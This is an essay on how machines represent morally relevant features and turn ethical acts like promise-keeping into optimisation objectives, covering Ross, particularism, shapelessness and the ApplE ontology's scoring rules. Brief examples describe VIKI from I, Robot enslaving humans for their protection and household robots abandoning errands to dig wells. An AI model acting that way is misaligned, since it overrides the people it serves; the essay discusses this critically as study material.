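# How machines represent moral features and turn ethical acts into goals

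## Ontologies, objectives and ethical acts

Machine ethics and AI alignment are neighbouring fields that try to get artificial agents to behave acceptably. Machine ethics is about how machines should treat people and one another, and it has usually taken its standards from moral philosophy. AI alignment is about making AI systems do what people intend and value. Both fields face two problems when someone wants a machine to perform an ethical act such as keeping a promise. The first is whether the machine can represent the facts that make the act right. The second arises because most modern AI systems work by optimising something, so someone has to restate the act as an objective, which may not capture everything that matters about the act.

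The worry about restating ethical acts as goals is older than the worry about representing moral features. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that before we start a machine we cannot interfere with, we should make sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, traces the alignment field to that warning. Machine ethics took shape in the 2000s. Its researchers mostly wrote moral rules in formal logic, which made representation the pressing problem, because a logical rule about promises needs a symbol for promises. Vishwanath and Slavkovik write in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that alignment researchers tend to draw on political philosophy and human consensus, partly because moral philosophers do not agree on a theory. They think neither field is closer to securing ethical behaviour.

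The two fields have since met in reinforcement learning, a technique in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik describe the idea behind much of this work, which is that moral good and evil are just more goals for the user to specify and can go into the reward with the rest. They call this idea sensible but think that the people who act on it typically overlook what philosophers have worked out about the structure of morality.

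### A promise and a fallen stranger

At noon Ana, who cannot leave her flat, asks her household robot to bring her medicine at six. The robot tells her it will. At a quarter to six, on the way back from the pharmacy, it comes across a stranger who has fallen in the street and cannot get up. Helping will take half an hour. A late dose will leave Ana uncomfortable but in no danger. (Whether a robot can promise in the full sense is open to dispute. Ana has relied on its word either way.)

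A person in the robot's place would notice several morally relevant features at once, meaning facts about the situation that count morally for or against an act. Ana is owed a promise, and she depends on the robot because she took its word and arranged nothing else. The stranger's need is more urgent than Ana's, and the stranger depends on whoever happens to pass in an otherwise empty street. A person would ignore the colour of the stranger's coat because it is morally irrelevant. Few of the relevant facts are visible. A camera could detect the fall, but nothing in the street shows that a promise was made.

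Philosophers have long used cases like this. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagined breaking a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident, and thought the breach plainly justified. Few people disagree, and the robot should stop for the stranger. But an assistant that gave way to every greater need would never reach Ana. Baum tells a story in which philosophers discover the true moral theory and engineers build it into every household robot. The robots go out for the weekly shopping and never come back. They dig wells instead, because there is always someone in greater need than the family that wants groceries.

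### Two senses of ontology

In philosophy an ontology is a theory of what exists. Computer scientists use the word for something humbler. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology*, defines it as a set of primitives for modelling some domain, typically classes, attributes and relationships, with constraints on their consistent use. An engineer writing one for Ana's robot might include the classes Person, Medicine and Promise, an attribute for the time something falls due, and a relation OwedTo. The conversation at noon then becomes a handful of entries: there is a promise, the robot made it, it concerns the medicine, it is owed to Ana, it falls due at six. The engineer might add a rule:

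∀x (Promise(x) → ∃y (Person(y) ∧ OwedTo(x, y)))

In words, the rule is that every promise is owed to some person. It does not imply that any promises exist. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* notes that one can specify that a unicorn would have a horn without claiming that unicorns exist.

The concepts an engineer leaves out matter just as much. In one of the encyclopedia entry's examples, software that supports drug synthesis might have no concept of a drug interaction, because the task does not require one. Similarly, a courier firm's ontology would probably include Parcel, Address and Deadline, but not Promise. It would represent the robot's six o'clock promise to Ana as a deadline, with a time but no person to whom it is owed. General-purpose ontologies would not fill the gap. The entry lists their contents as physical and abstract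 things, processes, attributes and relations, with roles in some cases for who acts and who is acted on. These could record that the robot said something to Ana, but not that saying it created an obligation.

Gruber points out that a program can follow an ontology in all its inputs and outputs without using the ontology's terms internally. In the other sense of the word, an ontology is internal to the program. Many systems now learn a world model, a neural network trained to predict what it will observe next, without anyone giving it a list of classes. The model's ontology is the set of distinctions that its internal variables draw, so it treats two situations as the same if they produce the same internal values.

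If engineers trained the robot's model on video of streets, it would very likely distinguish a person lying down from a person standing up, because the two move differently a second later. Knowing about the promise would not help it predict the video. A model also trained on conversations and what people do after them might have a variable for promises, since people who have promised to come tend to turn up. But that variable could represent only the prediction "likely to arrive at six" and not the moral fact "owes it to Ana". Readers can look up which of the two the engineer meant in a written ontology, but they have to run experiments to find out which one a learned ontology represents.

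### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for what an agent does with such distinctions. A state is a combination of values for a set of variables. In each state the agent can take one of several actions, and the action leads, sometimes only with a certain probability, to another state. A reward function gives a number to each step. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, and training searches for the policy with the largest long-run total of reward. With rewards invented for the purpose, part of the robot's evening looks like this:

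| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.45, medicine due at six, stranger on the ground | walk on | 6.00, Ana has her medicine, stranger still on the ground | 10 |
| 5.45, medicine due at six, stranger on the ground | stop and help | 6.15, stranger safe, medicine overdue | 0 |
| 6.15, stranger safe, medicine overdue | walk on | 6.30, Ana has her medicine late | 4 |

Walking on earns 10. Stopping first and walking on afterwards earns 0 + 4 = 4, so the best policy under these numbers leaves the stranger on the ground. If the designer pays 20 for helping, the totals become 10 and 24, and the best policy stops. (Designers usually discount later rewards as well, which would change neither result.)

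Ana would describe the goal as having her medicine by six. The objective is the quantity or condition that engineers build or train a system to optimise, in this case the total of the right-hand column. People often use the two words interchangeably, usually without harm, but somebody chose the objective to stand in for the goal, and the first set of numbers was a bad choice.

The standard setup, a Markov decision process, also assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The robot's earlier promise can therefore affect its behaviour at 5.45 only if a variable in the present state records it, as the words "due at six" do in the table. Without those words, the ontology would represent an evening on which the robot made the promise and an evening on which it did not as the same state. Because a policy assigns behaviour to states, the robot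 would then behave the same way on both evenings, whatever rewards the designer chose.

### Required, good, fitting, and reasons

Earning the most reward is not yet a moral verdict, and moral verdicts are not all of one kind. Knoks and Slavkovik sort the vocabulary into four classes. Deontic categories concern what one must or may do: required, permitted, forbidden. Evaluative categories concern value: good, bad, better, neutral. Fittingness categories concern whether a response suits the situation. A robot that stopped for the stranger only because bystanders were filming would do what is required, but its response would not be a fitting one. Reasons, finally, are facts that favour an act or count against it. The stranger's fall is a reason to stop and the promise is a reason to walk on. (Thick concepts such as *cruel* and *generous*, which describe and evaluate at once, do not sit tidily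 in this scheme.)

It may look like hair-splitting to keep *required* apart from *good*. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, gives five structural differences between them, and most have consequences for anyone who wants to put morality into numbers:

- Goodness comes in degrees and requirement does not. One act can be better than another, but no act is "more required" than another.
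- Between good and bad lies a neutral middle. Nothing lies between required and forbidden in that way, since an act that is merely permitted is not halfway to being an obligation.
- Bad is the reverse of good, whereas forbidden is just the absence of permission.
- *Required* and *permitted* define each other: an act is required exactly when leaving it undone is not permitted. *Good* has no such partner, and it can be good to do something and also good not to.
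- Whether an act is required depends on what else the agent could do. Put a paramedic within earshot, so that the robot could call her over and walk on, and it is no longer required to stay for half an hour. Helping the stranger is as good a thing as it was before.

Knoks and Slavkovik take their table of these differences from Berker but reverse the last one, making *good* the category that depends on alternatives. Berker's version seems correct, given the paramedic example.

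Berker gives an example of researchers treating moral requirements as matters of degree. In a much-cited experiment, the psychologists Cushman, Young and Hauser asked people to rate actions from 1 to 7, with 1 for forbidden, 4 for permissible and 7 for obligatory. A 3 has no clear meaning on this scale, unless an action can be a little bit forbidden. A reward function invites the same confusion because its numbers come in degrees, which makes them look more like amounts of goodness than like requirements.

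The fourfold scheme is disputed. Berker denies that reasons form a single family, because having decisive reason to do something is a kind of requirement, being reasonable is a kind of fittingness, and the bare relation of favouring an act behaves, if anything, like an evaluative one. Berker also suspects that *right* is not a deontic word, because "Do the right thing!" hardly means "Do the permitted thing!" Berker concedes that this second view is clearly a minority one, but it suggests that *required* is the more exact term.

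### What remains of an outweighed promise

"Required" is a verdict on the whole situation, and a reason is one of the things that go into that verdict. Philosophers call verdict categories overall and the categories that feed into them contributory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* sets out a standard account, on which an act is permissible when the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative, and required when it is the only permissible act. In the entry's example, which is close to Ana's case, someone on the way to meet a friend at a café, as promised, sees a child in a burning building. If the promise has 25 units of weight and the child's life has 100, saving the child is required.

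The units are only illustrative, and a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm shows a problem with using them. Suppose that saving the child means severe burns. If the only options are to save the child or stand and watch, one may stand and watch, so the reason for watching must weigh at least as much as the 100 units for the child. Now add the option of going to the café as promised. Watching becomes wrong, because one could at least have kept the promise, so the reason for watching must weigh less than the promise's 25 units, and no single number can meet both conditions. The encyclopedia entry considers letting the weight vary with the alternative. The reason for watching would weigh 500 units against saving the child, because watching spares one the burns, and nothing against going to the café, because one avoids the burns either way. A designer who stored one fixed number for each reason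 could not reproduce these judgements.

Ross had a deeper objection to treating the whole matter as a sum. Under the rival theory, which Ross associated with G. E. Moore, an act is right when it produces the most good. Ross asked readers to imagine that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would produce 1,001 for someone who had been promised nothing. Hardly anyone thinks the extra unit justifies breaking the promise. Ross complained that in Moore's theory other people have only one morally significant relation to the agent, that of possible beneficiary, when they may also be promisees, creditors, children or friends. In computer science terms, Ross was objecting that the theory's ontology is missing relations.

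Ross's own account starts from what he called prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and relieving distress. An act tends to be one's duty because of one element in its nature, but whether it actually is one's duty depends on its whole nature. Ross considered this tendency real, and admitted that the name "prima facie" wrongly suggests an illusion. He compared it to mechanics, where gravity pulls a body in one direction but the body's actual movement depends on every force acting on it. No formula leads from these tendencies to a verdict, which he thought we reach much as we judge a poem that is beautiful in some respects and not in others.

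This is why the promise to Ana still counts after the stranger's need has outweighed it. Helping the stranger does not undo the fact that the robot made the promise. Ross writes that a person who rightly breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress feels "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and recognises a duty to make it up to the promisee somehow. Knoks and Slavkovik likewise use the outweighed promise to explain why one owes the friend an apology even after doing what was right. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, count such residual duties among the features of promising that a theory has to explain.

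The duty to make amends is harder to dismiss for a robot than compunction, which is arguably irrelevant because the robot may feel nothing. Making amends calls for behaviour, such as ringing Ana from the street or explaining the delay at the door. In the table above, the state at 6.15 includes an overdue delivery but not a broken promise, and the only available action is to walk on. For the robot to make amends to Ana, its designer would have to add a variable for the broken promise, an action that responds to it, and an objective that favours taking that action.

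## What makes a feature morally relevant, and whether it follows a pattern

A designer who gives the robot a variable for the broken promise but none for the colour of the stranger's coat has judged that the promise matters morally and the colour does not. Designers can make such judgements one by one for situations they foresee, but for other situations the robot needs something more general, such as a list of morally relevant features or a rule for recognising them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a list or rule exists, though nearly all accept a principle that seems to guarantee one.

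The principle is supervenience: two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If the robot ought to stop for the stranger on Monday but ought to walk past on Tuesday, there must be some non-moral difference between the two evenings. Perhaps on Tuesday Ana needs the medicine to stay alive. With N(x) for the complete non-moral description of a situation x, and M(x) for its moral character, the principle is:

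N(x) = N(y) → M(x) = M(y)

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, notes that supervenience is strictly a claim about two things varying together. Most philosophers also think that an act is cruel because of its other features, but supervenience alone does not imply that.

The formula makes M a function of N, and computers are good at functions, but this one might be no better than an enormous table with one row for each complete description of a situation, including details such as coat colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), philosophers on all sides generally agree that such a table would not amount to a set of moral principles. It would be full of irrelevant information and would explain nothing.

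Supervenience alone would not help anyone judge a new case. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features are enough to describe any situation, so that there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. Supervenience permits every way of sorting them into cruel and not cruel. If a learner sees 1,000 of them, correctly sorted, and is then asked about another, exactly half of the sortings that agree with those examples make the new situation cruel, so supervenience gives the learner no reason to prefer either answer.

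A designer therefore needs more than supervenience, and could be hoping for any of three things:

- A pattern exists: cruel acts have something in common besides being cruel.
- Someone can state the pattern briefly, as a definition or a rule.
- A learner can pick the pattern up from examples.

These three claims are largely independent. Most people can recognise hundreds of faces without being able to say what distinguishes any of them, so they have learned patterns they cannot state. A pattern can also be short to state but hard to learn from examples. A cipher may consist of a few lines of code and a short key, yet good ciphers are designed so that an eavesdropper who has seen thousands of messages alongside their scrambled versions still cannot unscramble the next. People often use an argument for or against one of these claims about moral patterns as if it settled another.

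### Cruelty and its instances

The best-known doubts are about thick concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts *kind*, *courageous*, *tactful* and *cruel* with thin concepts such as *right*, *bad* and *ought*. An engineer might expect thick concepts to be easier to program, because calling an act cruel gives a better idea of what happened than calling it wrong does.

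R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie thought that an evaluative word picks out some neutral feature of acts, to which the speaker adds an attitude. If so, an engineer could program the neutral feature and leave out the attitude. In 1981 John McDowell replied that there might be no such feature. He argued that however many cruel acts we list, there may be no way to group just those acts together in non-evaluative terms. Philosophers now call a concept shapeless if its instances can't be grouped this way. As Roberts explains it, a concept's shape is whatever unites the things that fall under it, and the shapelessness thesis is that evaluative concepts have only an evaluative shape. If that is true, coining a new word for the neutral feature would not help, because there would be no such feature to name.

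The thesis gets its appeal from examples, and Väyrynen collects several in *Shapelessness in Context*. In Margaret Little's example, kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt, and forgetting to send a party invitation may all be cruel, whereas a doctor who performs a spinal tap causes pain without being cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, a child badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or it might be kind if her teeth are at risk, but sharing might be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Roberts adds that a person can be tactful by slipping out of a conversation unnoticed, by staying and drawing attention to themselves, or even by rudely interrupting someone who is about to blunder.

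Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cruel acts share no descriptive feature that sets them apart from other acts.
2. A machine's ontology contains only descriptive features.
3. A machine can sort new cases only by some finite combination of the features in its ontology.
4. A competent person can sort new cases correctly.
5. So no machine can sort new cases as a competent person does.

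The examples suggest that cruel acts have little in common in descriptive terms, but a finite list can cover things that have nothing in common. An airline might forbid passengers to pack fireworks, fresh meat and car batteries, and a program could check for all three. The conclusion follows from the first premise only if the list of ways to be cruel would never be finished and no finite combination of features would ever replace it. That is a much stronger claim than a handful of examples can establish.

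Nor has anyone offered much of an argument for shapelessness itself. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it. Väyrynen found no direct argument for it in the literature, and the strongest conclusion he saw anyone explicitly defend was that evaluative concepts are shapeless for all we know. He replies that, for all we know, they are not. (The premise about ontologies is shaky too. An engineer can write a class called Cruel as easily as one called Parcel, though something still has to decide which acts belong in it.)

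Defenders of shapelessness often appeal to an imaginary outsider who watches how a community uses the word "tactful" without sharing its evaluations. It seems implausible that the outsider could learn to predict the community's next use of the word, and shapelessness would explain why. But Roberts, who thinks that anyone who takes thick concepts to be irreducible must accept shapelessness, shows that there are other explanations. Perhaps calling an act tactful means that it is good because of certain unspecified features that have to do with concern for other people's feelings. There could then be a definite set of such features, even though the meaning of the word does not list them. The outsider would probably fail to find them, but only because it is hard to do without making any evaluations. That matters a great deal to a designer, because the task would still be possible.

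Väyrynen's main objection is that words that have nothing to do with value also resist definition. Philosophers have struggled to define *red*, *horse* or *painful* without using those very concepts. *Cruel* may therefore resist definition because of something general about words, rather than something special about ethics. I think this is the most useful point in the debate for anyone building machines, because image-recognition software finds horses in photographs without being given a definition. Väyrynen also makes clear that a pattern too complicated for us to put into words would still refute the shapelessness thesis. The examples of cruelty and tact are good evidence that nobody can state a pattern briefly, but weak evidence that no pattern exists, and weaker evidence that nothing could learn one.

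### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, has a different objection to lists of morally relevant features. He argues that the features do not behave consistently. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes particularism as the view that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths, so that it is "judgment all the way down". A more cautious version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, allows that some principles may exist but treats them as crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need.

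The main argument for particularism starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that favours an act in one situation may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act. Levine gives two of Dancy's examples in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*. Having borrowed something is usually a reason to return it, but not if you learn that the lender stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but telling a Gestapo agent even the time of day would be regrettable.

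The promise to Ana can lose its force in a similar way. Suppose she calls at five and tells the robot not to come. The promise now gives the robot no reason to go, and it owes her no apology for staying away. But when the stranger falls, the promise still counts and the stranger's need outweighs it. A program that gave promises one fixed weight would wrongly deliver the medicine even after Ana's call. In Dancy's terms, her call is a defeater because it stops the promise from being a reason. An enabler is a condition that must hold for something to be a reason at all, and intensifiers and attenuators make a reason stronger or weaker.

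None of this shows that there is no pattern. Programmers write rules with conditions all the time, and one for promises might begin like this:

Promise(p) ∧ ¬Released(p) ∧ ¬ObtainedByFraud(p) → p is a reason to do what was promised

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two of Dancy's critics, point out that holism is compatible with rules of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think Kant accepted one such rule, that the happiness an act would bring counts in its favour if it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Dancy answers that if reasons are holistic, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". But that depends on what goodness is. If being good were simply being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasures are good except when they are malicious.

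Particularism is a problem for the designer only if the list of conditions that affect moral reasons is endless. McKeever and Ridge argue that it is finite. They say a wise person reliably judges new situations correctly, which would be impossible unless a finite number of features could be reasons and a finite number of conditions affected them in regular ways. Their critics reply that they exaggerate this reliability, since even a wise person can fail in utterly novel circumstances. This reply should reassure engineers, because a machine that only had to match a wise person would not need a complete list either.

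### Learning from finitely many cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral relevance follows a pattern. They begin with how moral judgements respond to descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we change our minds. If we then learn that many more people died as a result, we think it wrong again.

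Their argument against particularism is about how anyone learns to do this. A child hears adults call a limited number of acts wrong or cruel, then applies the words to acts that nobody has discussed with her. If those acts had nothing in common, she would have nothing to learn. The twenty-feature example shows why this argument is powerful. With no pattern beyond supervenience, a child would judge the next case no better than chance, and children do much better than that.

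Dancy replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that although we learn moral concepts from instances, it does not follow that the instances share the kind of similarity only a generalist could accept. Perhaps the similarity is real but visible only from an evaluative point of view. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, suggest that reasons may be like tin openers in this respect. Every tin opener is a physical object, but purpose is not a concept in physics, so grouping tin openers together makes no sense in physical terms. Their similarity is obvious, though, to anyone who has wanted to open a tin.

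Jackson, Pettit and Smith also hold that words apply to things because of what the things are like, which seems to require a descriptive pattern. Tsu, in *Shapelessness and predication*, thinks this objection to particularism is weaker than it looks, though he does not claim to have proved the view. It seems possible for each cruel act to be cruel because of what it is like, even if there is no single way in which all cruel acts are alike.

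The tin-opener reply may be right about what unites cruel acts, but it does less to show that a machine couldn't recognize them. The child's brain somehow gets from light and sound alone to the verdict "cruel". If a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, some program would sort cases just as she does, mistakes included. That program might be impractically long, and it might work by reproducing her human concerns, in which case the pattern would lie partly in her and partly in the acts.

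McDowell argued that even in mathematics, continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations that people acquire when they are taught the rule. If he is right, whether examples are enough depends on the learner. A child who dreads being left out can easily see what a missing party invitation has in common with a kick. A machine without that dread would have to find the connection elsewhere, perhaps in the vast amount written by people who feel it, and experiments on language models suggest that this sometimes works. Jackson, Pettit and Smith therefore have a good argument that creatures like us can learn a pattern, but they do not show that anyone can state it briefly or that every kind of learner could find it.

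### Practical wisdom as a program

Aristotle thought that living well takes both good habits and *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Groff and Symons argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that no machine could have practical wisdom. For the sake of argument, they allow that engineers could train a system on a large set of praiseworthy decisions until it also met expectations in new circumstances. They call this lesser ability "nice teenager level", after the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's observation that nice adolescents want to do the right thing but cannot always tell what it is.

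The teenager cannot rank considerations of different kinds. In one of Groff and Symons's examples, a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day gets the chance to spend a night away seeing a band he has wanted to hear all his life. The teenager insists that a promise is a promise, but at least some adults would forgive the man for going. Groff and Symons doubt that training could produce this sort of judgement. If engineers trained a system on examples of respect for persons and examples of fairness, the two could conflict over how to share out medical resources. The engineers could add a third set of examples to settle which should take priority, but Groff and Symons ask whether that set would then need ranking too.

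The regress is avoidable because engineers can train the system on whole cases in which respect and fairness conflict, with a verdict on each, instead of teaching the two separately and then adding a way to rank them. People learn in roughly this way, and if every ranking required another ranking, wise adults could not resolve such conflicts either. Groff and Symons also cite Sparrow, a chatbot described by DeepMind in 2022 that could follow its rules fairly reliably and could not decide between them, but this is a limitation of one early system.

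Their more ambitious argument does not depend on the technology. They say that practical wisdom is by definition not a matter of rules or generalisations. A rule for acting wisely can be very short: do what the wise person would do. The trouble is that nobody can restate it in terms a program could use. This is the shapelessness thesis again, applied to wise acts instead of cruel ones, and it needs an argument just as much, which a definition of wisdom does not supply. By that definition, a program that gave the same advice as a wise person in every case would still not be wise, but Ana would get her medicine or her apology on the same evenings as she would with a wise person's advice.

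Groff and Symons concede that little of their argument will be conclusive for Kantians or utilitarians. They give good reasons to doubt that anyone could write practical wisdom down as a set of rules, but much weaker ones to doubt that a machine could learn to act as a wise person would. Their worry about conformism is more persuasive, because a system trained to produce the most probable output given its examples will tend to repeat the standards in those examples, including the bad ones.

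### Too strict or too flexible

In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan focuses on the words in moral rules. A designer who tells a machine not to harm people has to decide how freely it may interpret "harm", and Arvan thinks every option goes wrong.

One option is to give the machine a strict definition. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means, and a cautious designer might turn this into a ban on using physical force against anyone who is not physically hurting someone else. The machine then could not drag a person off an unsafe bridge. The designer could add an exception for bridges, but people disagree about what all the exceptions should be. If the designer instead lets the machine choose among interpretations, it may choose a terrible one. Arvan's example is VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, which is ordered not to let human beings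 come to harm and concludes that it must enslave them for their own protection.

Ana's robot faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If keeping a promise strictly means arriving by six, the robot leaves the stranger in the street, but if it means serving Ana's interests overall, the robot could find an excuse to skip almost any errand.

Arvan's third option is to let the machine learn its interpretations from human behaviour. He expects it to learn our failings too, citing a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and genocidal speech in less than a day. GenEth, a program for analysing ethical dilemmas, agreed with a panel of five ethicists 88% of the time, but Arvan objects that even 99% would be unacceptable if the remaining 1% included something like VIKI's decision.

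The choice between strictness and flexibility is less stark than Arvan makes it, because a precise rule need not be crude. Tax codes, for example, are precise and have many exceptions. Arvan would answer that people disagree about the exceptions. They do, but that shows only that no statement of the rule would satisfy everyone, not that no statement is correct. In objecting to learning, he assumes that machines can pick up patterns from examples, and he fears they will learn how people behave instead of how people ought to behave. Designers could train a machine on people's considered judgements instead of their conduct, which would help, though people's judgements are often wrong as well.

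Arvan's own solution is mental time-travel, psychologists' term for the ability to imagine different pasts and futures. He thinks people use it to anticipate how others will react, and so to keep negotiating what their moral words cover. A machine with similar capacities and motives would try to stay within the range of interpretations that the moral community currently accepts, though that range has vague edges and keeps changing. Ana's robot, for instance, might imagine her at half past six, hearing why her medicine was late, and decide to ring her from the street to ask what to do. She would very likely tell it to stay with the stranger. The method works less well when the community is wrong, since a machine that aimed to stay within the accepted range would have accepted slavery in most of the societies that practised it.

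## Moral features written as explicit classes, rules and scores

Philosophers have not settled whether moral features follow a pattern, but several engineers have picked the features they think matter most, written them into an ontology, and added rules that judge an act from its entries. In *ApplE*, one of the more ambitious attempts, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) set out to cover applied ethics in general, including medicine, business and the environment. An applied ethicist outlined the main classes, and the engineers wrote them in OWL, a standard language for ontologies on the web. A program called a reasoner can then work out what follows from the entries.

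### What ApplE can express

ApplE has two modules. The ethics module contains branches of ethics, such as bioethics, and principles, such as beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (not doing harm). It also contains three families of moral theory, and links consequentialism to an act's consequences, deontology to rules about the act itself, and virtue ethics to the agent's intention. The event-context module describes who did what to whom, when and where, in what role, with what intention and with what consequences. Each consequence has a severity, a duration and a utility (good, bad or neutral).

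Axioms fix how the entries fit together. In OWL's underlying logic, C ⊑ ∃r.D means that every C stands in the relation r to at least one D. The sign ⊓ stands for the overlap of classes and ⊥ for the empty class. Five of ApplE's axioms, lightly abbreviated, are:

- Action ⊑ ∃hasConsequence.Consequence. Every action has at least one consequence.
- ActiveAgent ⊑ ∃hasIntention.Intention. Everyone who acts has some intention.
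- MorallyRightAction ⊑ ∃upholdsPrinciple.EthicalPrinciple. Every right action upholds at least one principle.
- EthicalPrinciple ⊑ ∃violatedBy.Action. For every principle, there is at least one action that violates it.
- Consequentialism ⊓ Deontology ⊓ Virtue ⊑ ⊥. Nothing belongs to all three families of theory at once.

The axiom about right actions lets a reasoner infer that a right action upholds a principle, but not that an action that upholds a principle is right. This restriction is sensible because many wrong actions also uphold some principle.

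The last two axioms do not quite match what Aijaz and colleagues take them to mean. They explain the axiom about violations by noting that an action may violate a principle, but the formula implies that some action does. They take the axiom about theories to mean that the three theories have nothing in common, but it would allow something to be both consequentialist and deontological unless it was also a form of virtue ethics. Neither error matters much here, but both show that a precise formal statement can differ from the claim its author intended.

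### Scoring a doctor's prescription

ApplE uses if-then rules, not the listed axioms, to determine which acts are wrong. The rules are written in SWRL, a rule language that extends OWL. Aijaz and colleagues test them on a case from the American opioid crisis. A doctor prescribed thirty OxyContin tablets to a teenager in pain after dental surgery. The doctor meant well and wanted to spare the patient repeated visits, but did not fully understand how addictive the drug was, and the large dose was against policy. The patient became addicted. Aijaz and colleagues judge that the prescription upheld beneficence, violated nonmaleficence and responsibility, and was wrong.

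Their rule looks up a score for each of these features and does some arithmetic:

severity × utility × duration + intention + principle violated + principle upheld < 0 → the action is morally wrong

The table applies the rule to each consequence in turn, with scores invented for illustration:

| Consequence | Severity × utility × duration | Intention | Principle violated | Principle upheld | Total |
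|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Addiction | 3 × (−1) × 3 = −9 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −9 |

The reasoner applies the rule to every consequence of the prescription, and one negative total is enough to label the prescription wrong. The pain relief alone would not lead to that label, but the addiction does.

That is the verdict Aijaz and colleagues wanted, but the rule never weighs the addiction against the pain relief, which matters in other cases. Suppose a surgeon saves the life of an unconscious patient who could not consent, and the operation leaves a scar that aches mildly for years. With the same scores for intention and principles, the scar gives 1 × (−1) × 3 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −3, so the operation counts as wrong, even though the patient's survival gives 3 × 1 × 3 + 1 − 2 + 1 = +9. SWRL has no operation for adding up all the consequences first, because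 OWL always allows for further consequences that nobody has recorded.

The printed rule has two other gaps. It requires an agent with an intention, but doesn't require that this agent performed the action. If the ontology also contained a malicious pharmacist, the reasoner could add the pharmacist's intention to the doctor's prescription. The rule also applies only to actions that both violate a principle and uphold one, so a spiteful act that upheld no principle would need a different rule.

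Aijaz and colleagues publish no scoring rule for right actions, only the axiom that such actions uphold at least one principle. The doctor's prescription meets this condition because it upholds beneficence, but that doesn't establish that it is right. They do report that their rules classify Microsoft's programme for hiring autistic people as right. If the rule for right actions mirrors the one for wrong actions and requires a total above zero, the prescription is right because of the pain relief and wrong because of the addiction. The reasoner would attach both labels, or report a contradiction if the ontology did not allow an action to have both.

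ApplE has a third label, grey, for actions that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The example is development in India's Western Ghats, which brings jobs and better infrastructure but destroys a rare forest. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for grey actions may be too rigid. It requires good and bad effects to balance exactly, principles upheld to balance principles violated, and the intention to be neutral, so a case in which one side is only slightly better does not qualify. They expect the rules to work best when a decision clearly leans one way, though people rarely need an ontology's help with such decisions. For harder cases, they suggest adding a learning model or a program that reasons from past cases.

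The wrong-action rule would classify both of the options open to Ana's robot as wrong. Suppose each option gets the doctor's scores of +1 for a good intention, −2 for the principle violated and +1 for the one upheld. If the robot stops for the stranger, the effect of Ana's late dose is mild, bad and short, so the total is −1 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −1. If it walks on, the stranger's suffering is severe, bad and short, so the total is −3 + 1 − 2 + 1 = −3. The rule judges each act without considering the alternatives, even though what an agent is required to do depends on them.

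A designer could have the robot choose the option with the less negative total, and it would then stop for the stranger. But the choice would depend on who rated the consequences. If the late dose were rated severe and the stranger's suffering moderate, the totals would be −3 for stopping and −2 for walking on, and the robot would leave the stranger in the street. In the first version of their paper, Aijaz and colleagues admitted that it may be unclear what counts as mild or short-term, though they thought it easier to compare the options within one situation. In their own example, the text calls the pain relief mild, but the ontology lists it as moderate.

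### Exceptions and missing facts

Once the reasoner has labelled the prescription as wrong, no further fact can remove the label, because OWL and SWRL are monotonic. Adding information can produce new conclusions but never withdraws old ones. This is awkward for ethics, where a new fact often changes the verdict.

Suppose an engineer writes a rule that every promise gives the robot a reason to keep it. At noon the reasoner infers from the robot's promise to Ana that the robot has a reason to go to her. If Ana calls at five to release the robot from its promise, the reasoner still keeps that conclusion, even after the engineer records the call.

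Adding the condition ¬Released(p), as in the earlier rule for promises, is not enough, because OWL treats a missing fact as unknown, not false. At noon the ontology contains no statement that Ana has not released the robot, so the rule no longer gives the robot any reason to go. Somebody would have to enter that statement, then delete it when Ana called. They would also have to enter a denial for fraud and for every other exception in the rule.

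Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, therefore use a non-monotonic logic, in which conclusions stay open to revision. They work in Answer Set Programming, where the rule about promises could read:

reason(P) :- promise(P), not released(P).

The part after ":-" gives the conditions, and "not" means the program cannot show something to be true. At noon the program cannot show that Ana has released the robot, so it concludes that the promise gives a reason to go. After her call, the program can show that she has, so it no longer draws that conclusion.

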